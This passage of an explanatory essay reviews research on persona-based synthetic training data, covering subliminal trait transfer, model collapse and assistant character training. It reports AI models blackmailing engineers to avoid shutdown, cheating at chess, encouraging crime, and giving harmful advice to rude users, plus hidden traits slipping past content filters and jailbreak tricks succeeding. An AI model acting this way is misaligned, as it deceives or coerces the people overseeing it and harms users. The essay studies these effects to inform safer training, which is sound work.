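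2. **Subsets of one large collection.** These show whether students learn more from varied data once it exists. Jung and colleagues' results are good evidence that they do, especially on unfamiliar tests, but a developer can't tell from them how to write the prompts.
3. **Removing personas without matching difficulty.** Yin and colleagues' test shows that personas were valuable in their pipeline. Most of the benefit could have come from harder questions, or from avoiding near-copies that a simpler method would also have prevented.
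4. **Comparing finished data sets or models.** Persona Hub's MATH score and PiKa's lead over Magpie-Pro show that a whole recipe can work. They can't show which part of it was responsible, so they are the weakest evidence that students learn more because the prompts are varied.

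## Traits a student takes from its generator

The experiments so far tested whether students got better at a task. Students also copy traits the developer never asked for, such as a recurring phrase, a fixed answer structure or a preference. Varied prompts change the topics of the texts, but if one generator writes them all, any trait that appears under every prompt stays in the data.

Suppose a generator ends 40% of its answers with an offer of further help, no matter who is asking. If its prompts are written in the voices of ten thousand different personas, about 40% of the answers will still end that way. The student may even learn the habit more thoroughly, because the offer is now one of the few things the examples have in common.

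Developers can delete the closing offers if they notice them, but some traits pass to a student through text in which no reader would find them.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with an open model, in these steps:

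1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers. One prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, and the teacher answers 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
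4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining prompts and answers, leaving out the system prompt.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report on the study by the Spanish news agency EFE, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Students trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher encouraged crime and violence, even though the team had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

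In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. In their account, the student learns a similar shift as it learns to reproduce those numbers, which also makes it more likely to say "owl" when asked about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it was writing, the transfer almost disappeared. Cancelling the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the effect.

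### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The preference for owls did not pass from teacher to student when their base models differed, as with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition more closely with versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model. Some versions started pretraining from the same random weights, some saw the same data in the same order, and some shared neither. The researchers counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

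| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but without them the effect was usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to require training so long that the student's general language ability suffered.

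The condition matters less if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Persona-based data sets normally store only the text, so the table is more relevant to them.

### A fragile effect, or a matter of settings?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. The preference transferred best at middle ranks and did not transfer at all when the team trained all the weights.

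The trait also weakened when the system prompt changed. One student trained under Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time under that prompt, but only 19.9% under a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt.

Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that loved cats, a rank 1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. They reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each setting, so these figures are best cases rather than typical results.

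Transfer also varies by trait. Blank and colleagues found no transfer for four of the 16 animals they tried, and in those cases adding the teacher's direction to the original model's activations didn't change its preferences either. A student can also pick up a related trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". A trait other than the teacher's increased most in 75.3% of 900 evaluations, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's exact preference could miss the change.

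Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred traits more complicated than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some of these results required training on the teacher's probabilities, and the students always showed the traits much more weakly than their teachers.

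### What this implies for persona banks

None of these experiments used a persona bank, but several used varied prompts. In Nief and colleagues' version, the number prompts could take about 640,000 forms, though all were requests for the same kind of answer.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 instructions from Alpaca, the starting set for Evol-Instruct, and the team removed every text that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time. In another run with slightly different training settings, the student scored 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Alpaca's instructions cover many everyday subjects, so topic variety did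 not prevent the transfer.

In some cases, the signal that carries a trait doesn't depend on the prompt. Tang and colleagues counted how often their teachers used each number, then had a program draw numbers at random with those frequencies, ignoring the prompt. In the Pythia models, this random data still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. Changing the prompts would do little about such a signal. In the larger OLMo models, the random data produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer, so more of the signal lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

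Broader prompts may even help a trait spread. In one example of phantom transfer, a variant of subliminal learning by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher that favours the United Kingdom answers Alpaca instructions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites this work as evidence that traits can pass between different models when prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Later studies found faint traces of the preference in the wording of the answers. An essay question gives the generator more chances to leave such traces than a request for a list of numbers does.

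The number of distinct examples can matter too. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times, and at higher ranks the preference stayed weaker than after two passes through 25,800 different examples. A persona bank makes it easy to produce more distinct examples, so it could strengthen a hidden trait. But the number mattered less when Tang and colleagues trained on the teacher's probabilities. A few hundred texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

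Personas might still weaken a hidden trait. The researchers gave their teachers strong traits, and a generator's ordinary habits may leave a fainter signal. The prompt "You love owls" also works like a persona that the developer gives the answering model and then removes from the stored data. If ten thousand answers came from ten thousand such personas, their effects might partly cancel, or the student might learn whatever they had in common. To find out, a developer could give one teacher a trait, collect equal numbers of answers with and without personas, and compare students trained on each set.

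Which traits a student takes also depends on its base model. Ge and colleagues trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's solutions, and Yin and colleagues trained a Llama model on GPT-4o's answers. Hidden traits should pass weakly between such different models, but a student with any base model can copy a closing offer that appears in 40% of its training examples.

### One source model or four?

A developer can also vary which model writes the answers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, first released in November 2025, kept the questions the same and changed only the source of the answers. The questions came from the Dolly dataset, which also includes answers written by people. In one version of the data, a Llama model wrote all the new answers. In another, four models of similar size, including Llama, each wrote a portion of them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion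 parameters on each version and on the human answers.

They measured narrowing by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. They had each student answer about 1,500 new questions and calculated the original Llama's perplexity on those answers. A low value means the original model assigns the student's text a high probability. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets, for students whose training answers came from models of about their own size.

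| Who wrote the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.30 (0.17) | 1.20 (0.09) |
| One model | 1.26 (0.13) | 1.15 (0.07) |
| Four models | 1.38 (0.20) | 1.26 (0.14) |
| People | 2.68 (1.43) | 2.41 (1.15) |

Training on a single model's answers made the student's output more predictable and less spread out. Using answers from four models reversed this, but closed only about 9% of the gap between one model and people. Using the largest source models, with over 400 billion parameters, closed about 20% of the gap for the 70B student.

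Even this improvement comes partly from how it was measured. Text learned from Qwen or Gemma has higher perplexity under Llama simply because it is less like Llama's own, so perplexity could rise even if each source were equally repetitive. The researchers also found that using four sources helped preserve variety of wording, and this objection doesn't apply to that result. They saw less effect on variety of meaning.

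One trait measured directly was a model's preference for its own writing. The 8B model compared pairs of news summaries, and the score was its average preference for its own summaries minus its average preference for others. Training on one source lowered the score from 0.258 to 0.193, and training on four lowered it slightly further, to 0.159. Only training on human answers removed the bias, with a score of −0.013.

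Mixing generators can dilute a habit that remains when only the prompts are varied. If four generators each use their own stock ending in 40% of responses, each ending appears in only 10% of a data set drawn equally from all four. If one generator answers ten thousand different prompts, its ending still appears in 40% of the data. A habit that all four generators share also stays at 40%, and the comparisons between models described earlier showed that they share many habits.

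Data from several sources can also be compared. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for tasks with several data sets, a minority of which carry a hidden trait. It uses agreement among the data sets to keep the student from showing the trait, although training on any one of the affected sets still instils it. This comparison is not possible when all the data come from a single generator, even if the prompts are varied.

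Training on the outputs of several source models can also weaken a student's safeguards. The researchers gave their students harmful requests combined with known tricks for getting around refusals, and counted the answers that were both harmful and well written. When the 70B student had four sources, such answers became more common as the source models got larger. The researchers suggest that the source models' different ways of refusing may give the student conflicting signals.

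### What happens over repeated rounds

If a student later becomes the generator for the next student, small losses can add up to model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found that models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output gradually got worse at predicting human text. Guo and colleagues found in 2024 that variety of vocabulary and grammar fell more over such rounds than variety of meaning did.

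The outcome depends heavily on whether the earlier data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared both options in linear models, which are simple enough for exact proofs. The expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's synthetic data replace all earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if the new data are added to the earlier data.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that only estimates an average. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds a new random error of the same size, so after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times that of the first. If the data are added to a growing pool instead, those from round *n* make up only 1/*n* of it, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*n*². The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's squared error.

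### A rare style over three rounds

However, a generator's habits are systematic rather than random. In an example with invented figures, 8% of human letters use dry understatement, and each model writes this style half as often as it appeared in its training data. The table shows how common the style is in the training data under four policies. In the last row, each round adds a batch as large as the original human collection.

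| Policy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model text replaces everything | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% human text in every round | 8% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% human text in every round | 8% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Model text joins all earlier data | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4.4% |

Under the 20% policy, the human texts contribute 0.2 × 8%, or 1.6 points, in every round. In round 1, the model writes in the style 4% of the time and contributes 0.8 × 4%, or 3.2 points, which brings the total to 4.8%. The share then falls more and more slowly and settles at about 2.7%.

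Adding to the earlier data works best over three rounds, but the human share of the pool keeps shrinking. After 100 rounds, understatement would be at 0.9% and still falling. The proof for linear models doesn't rule this out, because it covers random errors, not a steady preference for typical text.

The amount of human text a developer needs depends on what they want to keep. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. However, it analyzes bell curves, not language, and its argument that pure replacement must fail relies on an inequality that normally shows two distributions are close, while the argument needs them to be far apart. In the example above, 1% human text does make a qualitative difference, because the style never disappears completely, but the style's share settles at about 0.16%, a fiftieth of its share among people.

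A developer who knows about the style can also restore it by requesting dry understatement in 8% of the prompts. This works only if the generator can still write it well, and it doesn't restore styles that nobody thought to request.

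## Does varied data weaken a model's intended character?

A student model also has traits that its developer wants to keep. For example, a company may train an assistant to speak plainly and admit what it doesn't know, then fine-tune it on a million texts written with personas. Whether this weakens the assistant's character probably depends on whether the personas ask the questions or answer them.

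### One question in two data sets

Suppose a user asks whether a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit over a scratched floor. In the first data set, the user varies. A nurse asks in two hurried lines, a retired carpenter describes the depth of the scratch and the price of sanding it out, and a student mostly worries about next month's rent. The same assistant tells all of them that landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear, says that it doesn't know the lease or the local law, and suggests asking for an itemised bill.

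In the second data set, the question is always worded the same way, but the answerer varies. None of the answerers admits to not having read the lease. A combative lawyer tells the tenant to sue, a man who owns forty flats suggests splitting the cost, and a grandmother consoles the tenant and then recommends paying to keep the peace.

Each data set contains three different texts, and a measure of diversity might score the sets about equally, even though the student model is trained on one character in the first and three in the second.

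### The case for dilution

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to give each kind of answer about as often as it occurs in the data. If the stored prompts don't say who is answering, the student that fits the data best is a mixture of all the voices. Suppose half the answers come from the intended assistant, which admits the limits of its knowledge in 90% of them, and half come from personas, which do so in 30%. The student will then do so about 60% of the time. It may also be unpredictable. For example, a tenant asking for advice could get an answer in the style of a lawyer persona or a grandmother persona.

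A developer can leave the persona descriptions in the stored prompts, so that the student learns to answer as a lawyer only when the prompt includes that persona. But the same weights produce every persona, so training one can change the others. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a preference from an instruction that appears nowhere in its training data. Training on ten thousand personas would therefore probably have some effect on the model's default character.

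### The case for consolidation

If one character answers ten thousand different people, nearly everything in the data varies except that character. The assistant's candour, for example, appears whatever the topic, the asker's profession or the length of the question, so the student model can't learn that it depends on any of them.

Suppose a student model could fit its training data with either of two rules. Under the first, the assistant always admits what it doesn't know. Under the second, it always does so with experts but only half the time with everyone else. Ten candid answers to experts fit both rules equally well, but ten to other people are 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely under the first. Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, but varied askers provide examples that count against the narrower rule, which should still make the trait more general and so strengthen the character.

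The argument works only if the assistant behaves the same way throughout the data. If the generator is candid with the carpenter but falsely confident with the nurse, the student learns the narrower rule. If the generator adjusts its tone to each asker, the student learns to do that too, as happened when Doan and colleagues restyled the user's messages and had a model write new answers. Unwanted habits, such as the closing offer of help, become fixed in the same way. Many kinds of varied data, such as a million maths problems with worked solutions, also contain few occasions for the assistant to show character traits like tact.

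### Which character is the assistant?

Both arguments depend on how a model acquires a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) proposed one account, the persona selection model. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a language model learns from its pretraining text to simulate many different characters, and later training assembles the assistant from them.

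Fine-tuning examples then act as evidence about who the assistant is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites two experiments that motivate this view. Models fine-tuned on insecure code shifted towards a malicious character, and models fine-tuned on archaic bird names shifted towards someone from the nineteenth century.

If this account is right, a single character should be easy to identify from its answers to ten thousand different users. Answers from ten thousand different personas are harder to attribute to one character, and the best match might be an actor with no settled manner of his own. The account doesn't cover how many personas would produce that effect, or whether labelling them would prevent it.

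### Characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* tested how much the other characters in a model's training data affect its default character. The researchers generated short stories about people who ask for and give help. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6 to write these stories on request, then tested the model in ordinary conversations unrelated to fiction.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where a simulated user was rude to it, but never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

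Preferences transferred too, even when no character stated them. In a set of 4,000 stories, each helper either worked on a spreadsheet or gave someone emotional support. The helpers gave good advice on both, but the narration hinted that they disliked spreadsheets, for example by describing fingers that paused over the keys, and that they liked comforting people. Before training, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 36% of the time. After training on these stories, it did so 16% of the time. After training on a set with the opposite preferences, it did so 66% of the time.

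The most useful result for the dilution argument comes from a model trained on stories with equal numbers of helpful and dismissive characters. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second data set swapped the bees and crows, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed, so the model had learned both habits and connected each with a type of person.

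The two habits had unequal influence even though each type had 4,000 stories. A voice's influence seems to depend on how closely it resembles the assistant, and the resemblance can be subtle. In another test, the helpers differed only in whether nearby objects, such as a branded cup, suggested an elite university. The assistant adopted the elite group's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%.

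This could make ordinary persona banks more influential than hostile or theatrical ones. Persona Hub contains many knowledgeable specialists, and a horticulturist who patiently explains drought-resistant plants resembles an assistant. In these stories, however, the researchers gave all the characters of one type the same odd habit. Ten thousand separate answerers from a persona bank might influence the student in different ways, and their effects might partly cancel out. The trained assistant also still identified itself as an AI and usually behaved as before when nothing triggered the habit. When the researchers mixed the stories with other data, some simple habits survived, but transfer was much weaker in the experiments that put two kinds of character in a pretraining-like mixture.

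The results also complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people in an office isn't direct evidence of who the assistant is, and responding to "don't" with facts about bees doesn't fit any familiar character. The researchers suggest instead that the model carries a behaviour over to any situation it represents internally in a similar way.

### Different voices, the same advice

Answers from many personas may also differ more in voice than in substance. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a skeptical character and an earnest one that ran on the same model with the same tools. When asked how to give a friend honest feedback on a weak novel, they sounded clearly different but gave much the same advice. If this is typical, a student model trained on answers from one generator's many personas could lose its plain manner but keep most of its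 judgement. However, a prompt created both characters, and nobody trained a student model on their answers.

### Eleven characters, three models

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open method for giving an assistant a chosen character through training. They used 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one, a remorseful one and a malicious one. They trained each character separately into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in three steps:

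1. The researchers wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One of the humorous character's statements begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. They built preference pairs. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a range of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student answered the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then trained the student to prefer the first kind of answer. Some prompts came from a public data set. Others were questions written to bring out the character's traits, which another model had expanded into a longer and more varied list.
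3. The partly trained student wrote about itself. It produced 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on these 12,000 texts.

Each student therefore saw one character respond to many different prompts, which is the situation that the consolidation argument describes.

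To measure the result, the team offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. The model then answered a real user's question, and a judge model guessed the trait from the answer. The team used 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each trait. Before training, the three models' trait rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.44. Qwen, for example, favoured methodical and formal behaviour, while Gemma was more excitable. After training on the loving character, the correlation rose to 0.87.

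The method can evidently give models with different habits very similar preferences. The exact figure is less certain, because GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

Another test checked whether the trained student keeps its character when the original model, before any character training, wrote the first answer in the conversation. The student then answered the prompt "Tell me more", and a separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters that second answer came from. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 would mean perfect recognition.

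| Model | After the preference pairs only | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts made the characters much more persistent. When the user told the model to stop role-playing, it stayed in character better, on average, after the full training than after training on the preference pairs alone. Models often dropped characters created by a system prompt when given such instructions.

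### Did variety in the self-conversations help?

Maiya and colleagues report that the self-conversations were "drastically more diverse in their prose" than the self-reflections. They say this diversity improved the model's writing after training and made model collapse less severe. They don't test this claim by comparing a student fine-tuned on varied self-conversations with one fine-tuned on the same number of repetitive ones. Instead, they compare students trained with and without the whole third step, which also added about 8 million tokens, new content and new formats. Any of these could explain the improvement, and the researchers call for experiments that vary the amount, diversity and source of the self-written data.

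One anecdote supports them. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama model tended to write about winter and moonlight. After training on the preference pairs for the humorous character, it still wrote about snowflakes, but after the third step it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

The experiment can't settle the dilution argument either, because no student was trained on more than one character. Training a student on the answers of all 11 characters, with and without their names in the prompt, would have tested it directly.

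### Introducing the character in pretraining

Minder and colleagues tried to establish the intended character much earlier in training. They started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text and selected about 51 million documents, a tenth of the total. These included every document a classifier rated harmful and an equal volume of harmless ones. At a random point in each, they inserted a comment of about 53 tokens, in which the intended assistant responds in the first person to the text so far and refers to a written constitution. A marker before each comment showed the change of speaker.

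The pretraining data contained writing by millions of people and comments by one recurring character on a wide range of subjects. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this data and compared it with others of the same size. One was trained on the comments only in the last stage of pretraining, and others not at all. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers in the intended character.

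Models that had seen the comments from the start were best at choosing the option that complied with the constitution. On moral dilemmas that their training hadn't covered, such as whether to hide fabricated results from a trial of a life-saving drug, they chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw the comments late, and 18 points less often than the ordinary model. These gaps were 4 and 2 points in smaller models with a fifth of the pretraining text. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

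Smaller runs bear more directly on the consolidation argument. When the researchers put the character's comments only in harmful documents, or only in harmless ones, the model was worse at following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks than when the comments appeared in both kinds of document. This suggests that a wider range of situations helps a model learn a character. But if the researchers simply left out the other comments, the model was also trained on about half as many, which could explain part of the difference.

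The voice of the comments also mattered. When they were in the third person, the model followed the constitution little better than an ordinary one. That seems to conflict with the stories about spreadsheets and bees, which changed the assistant's behaviour even though they were also in the third person. But the stories were used in fine-tuning, when the assistant already existed, and they showed a character acting instead of commenting.

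### Same questions, different answers

Minder and colleagues also varied the answers in the final fine-tuning while keeping the users' prompts the same. In one version, a model wrote every answer in the intended character. In the other, the answers came from the source data sets. Early comments on the moral dilemmas helped only when the fine-tuning answers were in the intended character. The researchers call this connection between the pretraining character and the assistant persona "binding."

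This is good evidence that the style of the answers matters even when the askers stay the same. It doesn't show how mixing several styles affects a model, because the study compared a matching style with a different one and didn't measure how varied either set of answers was.

Some of the character survived without support from the fine-tuning data. The researchers removed all fine-tuning answers that cited a particular article of the constitution. On prompts that called for that article, the model with early comments still cited it about a fifth as often as after the complete fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it.

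Minder and colleagues conclude from these results that later training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". That claim is too broad, because the experiment tested one kind of fine-tuning on small models, and a longer or better recipe might work. The researchers measured values mostly from the probabilities that the models gave to fixed options, because models of this size often hedged or refused when answering freely.

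### Harmless data can weaken a character too

The character that Minder and colleagues created weakened when they trained the finished models on 60,000 further examples from an educational chemistry collection, with no personas and nothing harmful in it. All the models became worse at following the constitution and at the moral dilemmas, although those with early comments stayed ahead. The success rate of one set of direct jailbreak requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection.

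Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, brought the jailbreak rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost values. A developer who adds a large set of persona-based maths problems could take the same precaution by including some answers in the intended character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports a related effect of narrow training. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Costa and Vicente tested whether such training also damages a model's ability to play roles. They had each model answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas from Persona Hub, with every question repeated ten times per persona.

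The consistency score is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers. A model scores higher if, for example, it gives its Himalayan tour guide persona the same opinion on respect for authority every time.

| Fine-tuning data | Models | Fall in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Four, from OpenAI and Alibaba | 75% on average |
| Secure code | The same four | 60% on average |
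| Harmful medical, financial or sports advice | Two Qwen models | 38% to 47% |
| Good medical advice | The same two Qwen models | 26% in both |

The measure is a reciprocal, so a 26% fall means the spread of repeated answers grew by about 35%. Harmless data therefore caused a substantial part of the damage, and most of it in the code experiments. In an abstract for ICML 2026, based on an earlier set of models, Costa and Vicente had instead emphasised the contrast between harmless and harmful data, calling the loss from secure code "partial" and describing the effects as specific to the training that causes misalignment.

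When repeated answers to a question disagreed, they still tended to differ by more after training on insecure code than on secure code. Most disagreements after secure code were of one point on the scale, while about half to three quarters of those after insecure code were of two points or more. The sizes of the code and advice results can't be compared, because the Qwen models in the code experiments had a learning rate twenty times as high as in the advice experiments.

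This evidence is indirect, because it concerns consistency in assigned roles rather than in the assistant's own character. It does show that training on a narrow data set with one voice and no harmful content can make a model less consistent. A developer who avoids personas for fear of diluting the model's character, and trains on ten thousand similar texts instead, may have the same problem. Neither team trained a comparable model on varied harmless data, so it's unclear whether variety would have reduced the damage.

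### Anthropic's account of varied situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes some of Anthropic's work on reducing agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while working with some independence. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic reports that three kinds of training each reduced agentic misalignment in Claude: documents about its constitution, conversations in which it answers difficult questions well, and "a diverse set of environments". The company attributes the misalignment mainly to behaviour that Claude learned in pretraining and that later training failed to discourage. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that constitutional documents combined with stories about a well-behaved AI cut agentic misalignment by more than two-thirds, although they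 were unrelated to the test scenario. It also reports that good behaviour generalised better after training on a broad set of safety-relevant environments.

This supports the consolidation argument, since the situations vary while Claude's intended values stay the same. However, it is a company's account of its own models, and it concerns situations where the model must make a choice, not descriptions of who is asking. Adding ten thousand different professions to ordinary requests might never test a model's honesty.

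How a student model generalises from its examples may also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on synthetic documents about a written specification of their behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A varied set of conversations may therefore fit more than one principle, and the documents can help determine which one the model learns.

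### Should an assistant have only one manner?

So far, "character" has included manner as well as values, but a person of steady character speaks differently to a grieving friend than to a careless colleague. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants vary their approach too little. They use "persona" to mean the approach taken in a single reply, so their "persona collapse" differs from the collapse of a simulated population.

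One study sorted human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit into five types. Three are constructive: supportive, challenging and practical. The other two are failed forms of these, comfort that indulges the asker and harshness that offers no way forward. Supportive replies made up 46% of the human replies and between 91% and almost 100% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of types was 3.87 for people and no more than 1.45 for any model. The size of the gap depended on which model judged the replies, but the gap was always in the same direction.

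One way to add variety is to train on human replies, which come from many different people. When Kumar and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the effective number of types rose from 2.33 to more than 4, about the human level, but the advice got worse. Where the human reply was a constructive challenge, more than half of the retrained models' replies were merely harsh. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each retrained model above the original only about a quarter of the time. The model trained on human replies alone also scored 23 percentage points lower on a test of following instructions and 18 points lower on school maths.

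That is the clearest sign of dilution among these experiments, but the number of voices may not be the cause. Popular Reddit replies can be cruel or careless, and a student model could learn those traits from a single adviser who wrote that way. Selecting the better human replies didn't solve the problem.

A more careful method worked better. The researchers used each human reply to suggest an approach and had the Olmo model write its own reply. They trained it on the replies closest to the human approach, then rewarded it for quality without reference to the human reply. Training on model-written data like this changed scores on the standard tests by at most 3 points. In a second study with 159 people, raters chose the resulting model over the original 56% of the time when judging which reply would help more in the longer term. They rated the two about equal on which reply the asker would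 prefer right away.

There is moderate evidence that a model gives worse advice when it always uses the same manner. The gain was small, and it may have come as much from rewarding quality as from the wider range of approaches. Raters also judged the new model's replies slightly more harmful, by 0.21 on a seven-point scale, and the study didn't follow people who had acted on the advice. Still, it gives developers a reason to measure manner and values separately. An assistant can comfort one tenant and challenge another without losing its character if it is honest with both, for example by admitting that it hasn't read the lease.

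### Varying the asker and the answerer separately

None of these experiments varies the number of askers and the number of answerers independently. A developer could do so with four data sets of equal size, built from the same questions by the same generator:

| | One answerer | Many answerers |
|---|---|---|
| **One asker** | The intended assistant answers one kind of user | Many characters answer one kind of user |
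| **Many askers** | The intended assistant answers many kinds of user | Many characters answer many kinds of user |

To test whether labels prevent dilution, the developer would also make a second version of each of the two data sets with many answerers, keeping the persona descriptions in the stored prompts as labels. After training, the developer would question all six students without any persona and count how often each showed the intended traits, including in situations that the data didn't cover. If the consolidation argument is right, the student trained on many askers and one answerer should do best in those new situations. If labels prevent dilution, the students trained on many answerers with labels should do nearly as well.
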